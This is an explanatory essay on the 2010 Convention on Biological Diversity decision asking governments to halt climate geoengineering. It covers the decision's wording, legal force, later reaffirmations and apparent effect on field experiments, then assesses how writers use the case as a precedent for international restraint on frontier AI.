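# The 2010 geoengineering moratorium as a precedent for international restraint on AI

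## What did the 2010 decision ask governments to do?

In October 2010, at a meeting in Nagoya, Japan, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted decision X/33 on biodiversity and climate change. In paragraph 8(w), they asked governments to ensure that no climate geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until certain conditions are met. Many people call this a de facto moratorium. Writers on AI cite it because nearly every state agreed to it, without a new treaty and before anyone had used the technology at scale. Some of them hope for similar restraint over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

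### Geoengineering, the treaty and soft law

Geoengineering means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. It covers two kinds of technology that share little beyond their purpose. Solar geoengineering, also known as solar radiation management or modification (SRM), would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, mainly by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Because it would not remove carbon dioxide, the oceans would keep acidifying, and stopping abruptly would cause warming to rebound sharply, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. One form, ocean fertilization, adds nutrients such as iron to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon.

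Solar geoengineering causes worry partly because it looks cheap. *Geoengineering faces ban*, a news report by Jeff Tollefson from the week after the Nagoya meeting, described a study commissioned by the geoengineering researcher David Keith. The study put the cost of injecting a million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, which would offset more than half of the warming humans had caused up to then. Many governments could afford that on their own.

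The CBD is a treaty on conserving living nature and using it sustainably. Governments adopted it in May 1992 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026*, 2026), and it now has 196 parties. They meet about every two years as the Conference of the Parties (COP), and the Nagoya meeting was the tenth, COP10.

A state that ratifies the CBD is legally bound by its articles. At meetings of the parties, delegates also adopt decisions by consensus, but no parliament ratifies these decisions, and the CBD gives the parties no general power to create new legal duties through them. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning that they guide states without legally binding them. Diplomats and courts may still cite soft law as evidence of how states understand their obligations, and a government that ignores it may have to explain itself to the others.

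### Paragraph 8(w), clause by clause

The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reproduces the full passage on its page *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. The passage asks governments to "ensure" that no geoengineering of the relevant sort takes place. This strong wording covers private projects as well as public ones, because a government that let a company go ahead would not be ensuring that.

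But paragraph 8(w) is one item in a list, and the much softer sentence that introduces the list applies to every item. In that sentence, the parties "invite" one another and other governments to "consider the guidance below" "according to national circumstances and priorities". Read literally, a government that considers the guidance and decides its priorities lie elsewhere has done what the sentence requests.

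The decision covers "climate-related" geoengineering activities "that may affect biodiversity". Until the parties agree on a better definition, a footnote defines geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, or removes carbon from the atmosphere, on a large scale and in a way that may affect biodiversity. The definition excludes carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants, which traps the gas before it reaches the open air. The halt therefore applies to both kinds of geoengineering, and critics have disagreed about whether it is too broad or too narrow. Ken Caldeira, a geochemist at the Carnegie Institution for Science, complained to Tollefson that the parties had failed to separate schemes to block the sun from less troubling ways of removing carbon dioxide. Neth Dano of ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had lobbied for the decision,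 reported in ETC Group's *Geoengineering Moratorium at UN Ministerial in Japan* (2010) that some delegations thought the definition too narrow because it omitted carbon capture. The parties did not define "large scale", so it is unclear how small an activity must be to fall outside the halt.

The parties' guidance applies while geoengineering lacks "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms". Under it, the halt lasts until there is "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and the risks, including social, economic and cultural ones, have received "appropriate consideration". The parties named no body to judge whether these conditions are met and set no date for a review.

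The guidance also leaves unclear when its restrictions would end. If states built a global control system tomorrow, the guidance's premise would no longer hold, yet a cautious government could still insist that the science had to come first. Governments would also differ widely over what counts as "effective" control. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment Should Get a Chilly Reception* raises this difficulty in arguing against negotiating a new moratorium. Elsewhere in decision X/33, the parties asked the secretariat to study the gaps in existing rules, and added that new mechanisms "may not be best placed" under the CBD itself.

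The parties based the halt on the precautionary approach, the principle that scientific uncertainty about serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. How much research this principle allows is still disputed. According to the University of Amsterdam, the law scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argued in the journal *Earth System Governance* in November 2026 that precaution rules out developing solar geoengineering and testing it outdoors, as well as deploying it. They reason that only full-scale use could show how the technology affects the climate and ecosystems, so any research programme able to supply the evidence would impose the risks it was meant to assess. A working paper published by the United Nations Environment Programme in May 2026 found solar geoengineering not viable at present, but presented continued research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent.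 If Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues are right, nobody can safely meet the 2010 condition of an adequate scientific basis, and the halt would continue indefinitely even though the parties wrote it as temporary.

Paragraph 8(w) of the Nagoya decision exempts small-scale scientific studies in "a controlled setting" if they are justified by the need for "specific scientific data" and preceded by a thorough assessment of their environmental impact. Caldeira found the exemption hard to apply. "What does 'specific' mean? Who is to determine the necessity of the data?" he asked. It is also unclear whether "controlled setting" covers a balloon flight in the stratosphere or a patch of open ocean, though it surely covers a laboratory. Keith was less troubled, and told Tollefson that he agreed with the basic message that small-scale research should move forward and large-scale deployment should wait.

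Paragraph 8(w) does refer to two binding articles of the CBD. Article 14 obliges parties, as far as possible and as appropriate, to assess projects likely to do significant harm to biodiversity. Article 3 restates the responsibility of states to keep activities under their control from damaging the environment beyond their borders. A party that permitted a harmful experiment might well breach these articles, but the breach would not depend on paragraph 8(w).

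### From Bonn to Yerevan

The Nagoya text was modeled on decision IX/16 C, which the parties adopted at COP9 in Bonn in 2008. That decision called for a halt to ocean fertilization, except for small-scale research. In 2010 the parties declared paragraph 8(w) "in line and consistent with" the 2008 decision. In paragraph 8(x), they asked governments to keep applying the 2008 terms to ocean fertilization and acknowledged the work of the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea.

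ETC Group, which had people in the room, reported that a small "friends of the chair" group worked out the geoengineering language in long late-night sessions, and that the chair of the climate talks called the result "a highly delicate compromise". Pat Mooney, ETC Group's executive director, told Tollefson that delegates from Norway, Switzerland, Bolivia and the Philippines were among those who had pushed for it. The compromise among so many positions helps explain why the decision uses a mild word, "invites", to introduce a firm one, "ensure".

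Two years later, at COP11, the parties reaffirmed the paragraph and added findings to it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 11 Decision XI/20* stated that no single geoengineering approach yet met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. The parties listed four competing definitions of geoengineering, including their own from 2010, and chose none of them. They noted that precaution, customary international law and the rules on impact assessment might all apply to geoengineering, but would "still form an incomplete basis for global regulation". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had already regulated geoengineering themselves. They also invited each party to report what it had done to follow paragraph 8(w).

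Few did, as the parties acknowledged at COP13 in 2016. In Decision XIII/14, reproduced on the *Climate-related geoengineering* page of InforMEA, the United Nations' portal for environmental treaties, they again reaffirmed paragraph 8(w). They also called for more research across disciplines into the effects of geoengineering on nature and society and into the options for regulating it. The parties evidently considered precaution and research compatible. ETC Group welcomed the decision as reaffirming a "global moratorium".

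The next reaffirmation came eight years later, in Cali in 2024. According to *COP16*, Mirna Inés Fernández Pradel's 2024 report for the advocacy group Third World Network, the parties had failed to agree on any text on biodiversity and climate change at COP15 in 2022, and their scientific advisory body had failed again in 2023. Paragraph 6 of the Cali decision, 16/22, reaffirms all the earlier decisions and "urges Parties, and encourages other Governments, to ensure their implementation" (quoted in full in ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium*, 2024).

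In diplomatic language, "urge" is clearly stronger than "invite to consider", but it is still an exhortation. The 2010 text that the parties are to implement is also unchanged, including its invitation to consider and its reference to national priorities. A group of Pacific island states led by Fiji had proposed strengthening the Cali text with a passage expressing deep concern at the growth of uncontrolled field experiments. By ETC Group's account, every party in the negotiating group had accepted the passage, but it was removed after Saudi Arabia objected in the final plenary. The parties did adopt a further request for information on what governments had done. In a separate decision on marine life, they recalled X/33 in a paragraph on coral bleaching, which is relevant because some researchers want to protect reefs by brightening the clouds above them, a form of solar geoengineering.

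COP17 met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A year earlier, a working draft from a preparatory meeting, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2025), would have had the parties reaffirm the 2010 and 2024 paragraphs and urge governments to "take into account" the geoengineering decisions, a weaker phrase than the one from Cali. The text that went forward from that meeting seems to have been weaker still. Fernández Pradel (2025), in *CBD*, reported that it only recalled the earlier decisions in its preamble, and that the parties did not take up campaigners' proposals to reinforce them.

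Governments in Yerevan signed off on all the major negotiating texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The secretariat's closing press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), does not mention geoengineering. The release had nearly 50 decisions to cover, so the omission is poor evidence either way about the wording of the climate decision, but it does suggest that geoengineering was not a major issue at the meeting. A week later, the HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition against geoengineering, was still asking governments to uphold the "repeatedly reaffirmed" de facto moratorium.

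### Is it a moratorium?

Paragraph 8(w) does not contain the word "moratorium". ETC Group used it in a press release of 29 October 2010, before the final plenary had met, announcing "a de facto moratorium on geoengineering projects and experiments". In the same release, its Latin American director, Silvia Ribeiro, said that any private or public experimentation meant to manipulate "the planetary thermostat" would violate the consensus.

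That claim is too strong, because nobody can violate an invitation in the legal sense, and the exception for small-scale studies allows some experiments. Mooney was more careful. He said in the same release that the decision would not inhibit legitimate research, and he told Tollefson that it would not stop small experiments but that governments would "think twice" about anything larger. Tollefson also called the decision a "moratorium" but noted that it was not legally binding.

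The Just Security essay, by contrast, describes the decision as a non-binding "invitation" to "consider" guidance and complains that people often stretch it into a moratorium on climate intervention in general. The essay treats this as one example of a wider pattern in which such texts come to seem stricter than their wording. Alia Hassan attended the Cali meeting for a group that promotes deliberation on solar geoengineering. She then wrote *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (2024), which says only that the 2010 decision "discourages" large-scale use until science can address the risks.

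The Just Security essay's legal reading is right, and the text of the decision leaves little room for another. The essay compares the decision with the 1982 pause on commercial whaling. Governments made that pause by amending the rules of the whaling convention, and it bound every member that did not formally object. The parties in Nagoya did not amend any rules when they adopted the 2010 decision.

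Still, campaigners have some basis for their label. Like a moratorium, the decision calls for no activities until these conditions hold. Governments have reaffirmed it by consensus three times, and in 2024 they urged one another to carry it out. "De facto moratorium" is a fair description if "de facto" is understood to mean that governments and campaigners treat the text as a halt, though no law makes it one. The label is misleading without its qualifiers. The HOME Alliance, for example, extends the moratorium to "all climate geoengineering approaches", including every form of carbon removal at sea, whereas the 2010 definition covers only large-scale activities that may affect biodiversity.

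### The absence of the United States

President Bill Clinton signed the CBD in 1993, but the Senate has never approved it, so the United States is not a party. American officials attend the meetings as observers without a vote, and they could not have blocked the consensus in Nagoya. The United States is therefore not one of the states counted in "nearly every state."

The United States is not a party to the Convention, but paragraph 8(w) also addresses its invitation to "other Governments", and an invitation binds a party no more than a non-party. Being outside the Convention matters more beyond that paragraph. The United States made no commitment under the decision that other governments could hold it to, and Articles 3 and 14 do not bind it as treaty law, although the customary duty to avoid serious harm to other countries does. The requests of 2012 and 2016 for reports on national measures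 went only to parties. In 2024 the parties "urged" each other to ensure implementation but only "encouraged" everyone else to do so.

On 29 October 2010, the day the parties adopted decision X/33, a US congressional report called for geoengineering research across the federal government. In its foreword, Bart Gordon, the chairman of the House science committee, argued that "failing to understand all of our options is also a threat".

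## Has the decision held geoengineering back?

The CBD has no inspectors to enforce paragraph 8(w), no body that rules on whether a government has followed a decision, and no penalty for ignoring one. Parties can take disputes about the treaty's binding articles to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only if both sides agree. The treaty places duties only on states, so a company that ignores the decision could face legal consequences only under the law of the country where it works.

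The parties did ask one another to report what they had done under the paragraph. The CBD's secretariat wrote to all of them in November 2013 and again in February 2015. Three replied to the first letter and four to the second. Britain and France replied both times, so five of the more than 190 parties answered. The secretariat summarised the replies in a 2015 note. Estonia wrote that it had no large-scale studies under way and that its ordinary environmental assessment law would cover any risky project. Britain described its existing regulations and listed its research projects. France sent a paper from its biodiversity research foundation, whose experts knew of no small-scale experiment in the country as of January 2014. Canada pointed to its support for stricter rules on ocean dumping, and Bolivia declared that nobody should use geoengineering.

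None of the five parties that replied reported stopping a project because of the paragraph. In decision XIII/14, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited those that had not replied to do so. Most countries probably had no geoengineering to report, so their silence is not a sign of defiance. But the reports cannot be used to distinguish governments that restrained geoengineering from those that had none to restrain.

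### Iron in the ocean

The earliest test came before Nagoya, under the 2008 decision on ocean fertilization. In January 2009 the German research ship Polarstern left Cape Town for the Southern Ocean with about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate. In an experiment called LOHAFEX, German and Indian scientists planned to spread it over about 300 square kilometres of sea and measure how much carbon the resulting plankton carried down. ETC Group and other campaigners objected that the experiment would take place in the open ocean, while the 2008 decision allowed only small studies in coastal waters. Germany's environment ministry, which had hosted the 2008 meeting, agreed and asked the research ministry to call the experiment off.

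The research ministry suspended the work, commissioned scientific and legal reviews, and let the scientists go ahead about two weeks later. The plankton bloomed, but small crustaceans ate much of it and little carbon sank. LOHAFEX is the clearest example here of a CBD text changing what officials did, though it only delayed the experiment and added a round of review.

In July 2012 an ocean fertilisation project went ahead without a pause. A company owned by the village of Old Massett, on the islands of Haida Gwaii off British Columbia, put roughly 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific. The American businessman Russ George ran the project, which was meant to feed salmon and earn carbon credits. The public learned of it only in October, during the CBD's COP11 meeting in Hyderabad, where campaigners called it a breach of the moratorium.

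Paragraph 8(w) asks parties to the CBD, including Canada, to "ensure" that no such activity takes place. In 2015 Canada told the CBD's secretariat that it had not authorised the three iron fertilization events of 2012 near Haida Gwaii, that it was still investigating them, and that nobody yet understood their full effect on marine life. The investigators relied on Canadian law against dumping at sea, which implements the London Protocol. Governments also sought a remedy through the Protocol, whose parties adopted an amendment in 2013 that would require permits for research on ocean fertilization and could extend to other kinds of marine geoengineering.

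### Balloons, particles and sea ice

Harvard researchers, including David Keith, spent years planning an experiment called SCoPEx. They wanted to send a balloon up to about 20 kilometres, release a small amount of calcium carbonate and measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, scheduled for June 2021 from northern Sweden, was meant to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to pursue. The project's own advisory committee recommended waiting, the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The website Green Launch attributes the project's failure to poor governance and Indigenous opposition, and notes that the team never released any particles.

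SCoPEx would have been a strong candidate for the exemption for small scientific studies in paragraph 8(w), but it still failed because it lacked local consent. An earlier British balloon project, SPICE, ended in 2012 over a conflict of interest.

In 2022 Luke Iseman, founder of the two-person American startup Make Sunsets, released two balloons carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide from Baja California in Mexico. He did not seek anyone's consent or tell the government, and he had no instruments to show where the gas went. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments, The Verge reported in *Mexico bans solar geoengineering experiments after startup’s field tests*. Its environment ministry cited the precautionary principle and the CBD moratorium. Campaigners had already called on the CBD's parties to oppose geoengineering, in an open call from the month before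 that is listed on ETC Group's *Biodiversity* page.

Mexico is therefore the best example of a government using the Nagoya text against a particular project, but its announcement may not have led to much. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later said Mexico had banned Make Sunsets, then had to withdraw the claim. The company told Green Prophet in *Make Sunsets is launching geo-engineered cooling credits with VC money* that Mexico never banned solar geoengineering.

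Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, which is not a party to the CBD. By April 2025 it had launched 147 balloons and sold 128,000 "cooling credits", each meant to offset the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Iseman told Inside Climate News that the largest balloons hold less than two kilograms of sulfur dioxide, so all 147 together carried less than 300 kilograms. By comparison, the cost study Tollefson described in 2010 assumed a million tonnes of sulfur a year.

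That April the EPA gave the company 30 days to answer questions about its launches, so that the agency could determine whether the Clean Air Act applied to them (reported by SRM360, a website that tracks solar geoengineering). David Bookbinder, a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, thought the agency's concern was absurd because the quantities were tiny. He was more worried that nothing in American law would stop a larger operator. The company was still in business in December 2026, when *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that it had 13 months of cash left.

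In Britain, the state funds geoengineering research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate and lists five outdoor experiments within it. Two involve spraying seawater to brighten clouds, and a third tests electric charge for the same purpose. Another would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere in a box beneath a balloon, then bring all of it back to the ground. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* lists that flight as upcoming, between 2026 and 2028.

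The fifth experiment has begun in Nunavut, Canada, where a team is pumping seawater onto Arctic sea ice to see whether thicker ice survives the summer. The team plans to continue over three winters (*Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)*). In December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the experiment, provided that ARIA confirmed compliance with all relevant laws, including those on Indigenous rights. The committee only advises, and ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision (ARIA's chief executive, 2025). ARIA still plans up to three small experiments in Britain, each of which must first go through local consultation and the committee's review (ARIA).

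Britain is a party to the CBD, and ARIA's limits on size and duration look much like the conditions of the Nagoya exemption. The sea-ice test may fall outside the decision altogether, because the parties defined solar geoengineering as reducing the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, and ice reflects sunlight that has already reached the surface.

Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has raised far more money than any other private venture in the field. A funding round in October 2025 brought its total to $75 million (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025, *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*). The company is developing a reflective powder that it describes as safer than sulfur, and wants governments to pay it to spread the powder in the stratosphere and monitor the results. According to the newsletter round-up *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, Stardust hopes for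 deployment by the end of the decade and has lobbied the US Congress.

Stardust planned to begin tests in April 2026 inside a modified aircraft flying at 18 kilometres. The aircraft would draw in stratospheric air and mix it with particles on board, so almost nothing would escape. But SRM360's *Stardust* page cites later reports that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. The page also records earlier low-altitude releases of materials such as the white smoke used in air shows. Stardust says these were checks of its measuring equipment.

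Stardust has its headquarters near Tel Aviv, and Israel is a party to the CBD. There is no public sign that Israel has restricted the company under paragraph 8(w). Stardust has instead written its own voluntary code of conduct (E&E News, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). It was still making its case in December 2026, when Kushnir and three co-authors, including Stardust co-founder Amyad Spector, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that the world has not decided whether to use the technology and that engineered particles could help build the instruments it would need to decide.

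### What explains the restraint?

As of December 2026, nobody has used solar geoengineering or ocean fertilization on a scale that could noticeably change the climate, but there have been small experiments. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* lists 14 solar projects, including cancelled and planned ones, and several went ahead in countries that belong to the CBD. If the decision has held anything back, it is large-scale use and perhaps some experiments that were never proposed.

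The absence of large-scale geoengineering since 2010 is weak evidence that the Nagoya decision prevented it. Scientists published the first papers on reflecting sunlight in the 1960s, as Gruener (2026) points out in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, but nobody deployed the technology in the four decades before the decision either.

The technology was also not ready. Gruener, whose organisation Reflective funds research on the subject, writes that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly. Reflective's plan for finding out contains 45 research activities. If a government wanted to start tomorrow, its own scientists could not vouch for the technology.

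Many of those scientists did not want to work on geoengineering. "Geoengineering has been pretty taboo for a long time," the climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*. Researchers feared that the prospect of a quick fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Hundreds of them signed a call for a non-use agreement that included ending public funding for the research.

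That reluctance is now fading. More than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), which attributes the change to growing despair over emissions. The campaign site Geoengineering Monitor reports that funding for solar geoengineering almost tripled in 2025, the year after the parties reaffirmed the 2010 text. If interest can grow this quickly while the text stays the same, the earlier lack of interest was probably due more to scientific opinion and the climate outlook than to the CBD.

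Cost is a weaker explanation. Rabitz (2023), in *Climate Engineering*, estimates that a global programme of stratospheric spraying might cost no more than a few hundred million dollars a year, even less than the estimate Tollefson reported. Small research budgets help explain why nobody has built the aircraft and monitoring systems for such a programme, but not why no government chose to pay for them.

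Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, argue that states have strong reasons to act alone. They call this a "free driver" problem, because one country can start cheaply and enjoy the cooling at once while the harms spread across everyone else. If they are right, the sixteen years of restraint since Nagoya are more surprising, and a defender of the decision could give it some of the credit, though Martin and Moore do not. They argue that existing international law would constrain a determined state only weakly, and they expect the temptation to grow as heat gets worse. They also warn that other countries might treat a unilateral programme as a security threat and respond with force. Any government considering such a programme would have to weigh that danger even if the CBD had never discussed the subject.

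The United States never joined the CBD, so it offers a rough comparison. It has not deployed geoengineering either. Local politics can stop a project there, much as it did in Sweden. In June 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, refused to let University of Washington researchers continue spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier. Make Sunsets did find the United States more hospitable than Mexico, as one would expect if the decision mattered. But Make Sunsets is one very small company, and Mexico may have acted as much out of anger at foreigners experimenting without permission as because of the decision.

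The decision's defenders have better evidence in ocean fertilization. Scientists added iron to the open sea about a dozen times between 1993 and 2009, then stopped for more than a decade. The halt came soon after the 2008 decision, and LOHAFEX had shown that a ministry might intervene while a ship was already at sea. A research funder could reasonably have concluded that another voyage was not worth the trouble. But the timing also fits two other explanations. LOHAFEX had produced a discouraging result, and the governments in the London Convention and Protocol were tightening their own rules over the same years.

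Such an effect would be hard to see from outside. Pat Mooney predicted in 2010 that governments would "think twice", but an official who thinks twice and drops an idea seldom announces it. The evidence would have to come from records of refused permits or rejected grants that cite paragraph 8(w), or from officials who recall abandoning a plan because of it. ARIA's drafting papers, for example, could show whether its staff designed their experiments to fit the Nagoya exemption or simply wanted to reassure the public. The most convincing case would be a government that had the means and a pressing reason to deploy but held back because of the decision, and no such case has come to light.

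Present evidence suggests that the decision has had only a small effect. It gave campaigners a text to quote and Mexico's government a precedent to cite when it announced a ban on private launches, and it may have discouraged further research at sea. There is little evidence that it is the reason nobody has tried to cool the planet.

### Attempts at stronger rules

Several governments evidently found the existing text inadequate and have tried to add to it. In 2019 Switzerland and a group of other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly, the UN's main forum for environment ministers, to commission a study of geoengineering and how to govern it. Switzerland withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia resisted. In February 2024 it proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering. The decisive opposition came from African countries, many of which wanted an agreement not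 to use the technology and feared that more study would make it respectable. Switzerland withdrew this proposal too.

At COP16 in Cali later that year, the Pacific states' attempt to criticise uncontrolled experiments failed because Saudi Arabia objected. None of these modest proposals would have banned anything. In a forum that works by consensus, governments that want no new rules can block a proposal, and so can governments that consider the proposed rules too permissive.

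In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended that the EU adopt an EU-wide moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering and work towards an international agreement against deployment. The EU and all its member states are parties to the CBD, so the advisers would have had less reason to recommend a moratorium if they had believed that the 2010 decision already reliably prevented deployment.

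Negotiators starting afresh might not do better. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other actors bargaining over stratospheric spraying. They failed to agree on a framework in any of them. Players representing states exploited the unclear distinction between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. The parties in Nagoya had left this distinction equally unclear.

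## How is the case used in arguments about AI?

Anyone who proposes slowing AI soon meets the objection that useful technologies always get built. Geoengineering makes a tempting reply. Writers on AI usually mention it only in passing, so the argument seldom appears in full, but its steps are these:

1. Geoengineering is cheap for what it might deliver, and many governments and some companies could attempt it.
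2. In 2010 states agreed to hold back, before anyone had deployed it and while the science was uncertain.
3. Nobody has deployed it at scale since.
4. So states could also hold back frontier AI, without a binding treaty.

The low cost matters because holding back is an achievement only if someone could go ahead and would want to. The timing matters because many people who worry about frontier AI think a halt would have to come before the dangerous systems exist. A reader made this point in a comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study of protest movements posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Countries were already using nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and genetically modified crops when they restricted them, the reader wrote, but they refused geoengineering before much testing had happened. The study's author agreed about the timing, but thought modified crops might be the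 better comparison because companies stood to profit from them.

### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion drawn from the case is that restraint is possible. To support it, a writer needs one real example of somebody who had the means and a strong motive to use a technology but held back out of concern about the harm. One good example would refute the claim that technology is unstoppable, and the writer need not mention the 2010 decision. Geoengineering is weakest as an example on motive, because if no government badly wanted to cool the planet, none was holding back.

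A bolder conclusion is that a nonbinding agreement can produce restraint. Supporting this requires evidence that the agreement changed someone's plans, because the lack of deployment alone is not enough. So far there is little such evidence beyond Mexico's announcement and the delay to LOHAFEX under the 2008 decision.

Still, a text can restrain people without binding them. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on delayed or abandoned technologies, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes how England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If a nonexistent law could deter investors, a CBD decision that many people call a moratorium might too.

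The most ambitious conclusion is that X/33 is a template for AI. This requires evidence that the decision worked and an account of which features made it effective, such as the near-universal consensus or the open-ended conditions. It also requires evidence that the same features would restrain governments and companies building AI. Maas, who is broadly hopeful about restraint, warns that its history "does not provide a blueprint for a reliable policy path".

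### The AI Impacts study

The fullest study of geoengineering written with AI in mind is Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop and what effects it might have. The study covers only spraying particles into the stratosphere. It is part of a project on technologies that somebody could have expected to gain a lot from, but did not pursue because of harms to others.

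Heninger estimated that spraying would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and benefit the world by roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, or about a thousand dollars for every dollar spent. He also allowed for indirect costs of up to about $100 billion a year from weaker solar power and possibly poorer crops. Even with indirect costs that high, the benefits would be 10 to 100 times the total cost.

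But no single actor would collect the trillions. Heninger estimated that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year net, compared with its existing climate policies. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies, with annual profits of $10–25 billion, might be able to pay for a programme that protected their market, but they would risk a backlash from customers and governments. Heninger thought their net gain would be marginal and that large countries were the most likely to act.

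These figures weaken the first step of the argument. Ten billion dollars a year is a modest gain for a large country, especially one that might have to defend its programme against angry neighbours. Heninger also assumed that spraying is much less risky than letting warming continue, which supporters of a non-use agreement would dispute. If they are right, governments that held back had good reason to do so, and their restraint is weaker evidence of what a government would do when a technology really is in its interest.

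Heninger described opposition at three levels, each of which blocks the next. The earliest was a taboo on publishing. By his count, only one or two papers on geoengineering appeared each year before 2006. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 appeared each year.

At the next level, outdoor experiments, Heninger counted two attempts since 2010 to test stratospheric spraying. Neither went ahead, though small releases and publicly funded field tests have since taken place. He gave two causes. First, most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and they also wrote the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which did not recommend experiments. Funding agencies followed those reports and local scientists, and rarely paid for the research. Second, when somebody did propose an experiment, environmental groups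 organised against it, with Indigenous groups where they could, and lobbied advisory committees and governments to stop it.

The last level is deployment, which no country has attempted. Heninger thought neither of two common objections to geoengineering was enough to explain why. The first is that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. He noted that governments did not set climate policy as a rational actor would, so nobody could predict how geoengineering would change it. The second is that the world has no system for governing the technology, but he replied that large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear. He thought countries held back mainly because, without outdoor experiments, nobody could show them how well spraying would work or how dangerous it would be.

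Heninger's account credits scientists and campaigners with the restraint, not the CBD. He called the international law on geoengineering "a hodgepodge of treaties designed for other purposes", some of which seem to encourage geoengineering. He also says geoengineering stalled because opponents stopped the research, which fits poorly with the CBD's 2010 decision, X/33, because that decision exempted small studies. If his history is right, it is good evidence that restraint is possible, but it also gives some reason to doubt that X/33 produced it.

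### What AI Impacts took from the case

Heninger concluded that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be built. He saw several similarities between AI and geoengineering. Both could bring global benefits far larger than their direct costs, a single actor could affect everyone with either one, and governance of both was unclear or missing. He also expected advanced AI to cost enough to limit the number of contenders, but not so much that only the largest countries could afford it. However, he noted that computers are getting cheaper faster than the aircraft needed for geoengineering, so the number of actors able to build advanced AI could grow more quickly.

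His main lesson for AI was that preventing research can prevent deployment. He added that scientific consensus affects which projects get funded, and that small groups of advocates can block individual projects. The Crutzen episode is less encouraging for advocates of restraint, because it shows that one prestigious scientist can break a taboo.

The restraint that Heninger described has since weakened as research funding has grown, and motives may also be changing. In *Planetary Power*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Lazard (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering to gain a strategic edge. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals has a reason to act that Heninger's calculations did not include.

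In April 2023 Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa drew broader lessons in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, but warned that the writing was "somewhat more confident than my beliefs". Korzekwa compared geoengineering with two other cases Heninger had studied. One was nuclear power, which many countries have banned or made very expensive through regulation. The other was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

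Korzekwa thought social norms accounted for much of the restraint in all three cases. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would probably be shunned by doctors as well as fined, and it might not survive. An oil executive who paid for spraying to protect the business would sound like "a Bond movie villain". Norms are usually local. France, for example, builds nuclear plants while Italy bans them. But scientists work across borders, so their disapproval of geoengineering carried weight in many countries. Restraint could plausibly become international in this way without a treaty.

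The three cases support restraint by norms alone to different degrees. With nuclear plants and medical trials, people disapprove of breaking rules that regulators can also enforce, and Korzekwa thought norms were strongest when combined with such rules. Geoengineering had no comparable regulator. Its norm worked by keeping researchers out of the field while it was still young, and Korzekwa doubted that this would work for AI, which already had a large research community.

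Korzekwa also noted that opposition could sustain itself. Critics object to experiments because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but nobody can show this while critics block the experiments. This could keep a technology unused for a long time without any government banning it.

Korzekwa said it was unclear whether the potential gain was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it was unclear who could collect it. He called this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He was not surprised that nobody had deployed geoengineering, since it would take effect within months or years and the costs of warming were not yet very high. A government can wait and still have the option later. He found the lack of research harder to explain. So the strongest evidence of restraint in this case is the lack of experiments, whereas step 3 relies on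 the lack of deployment.

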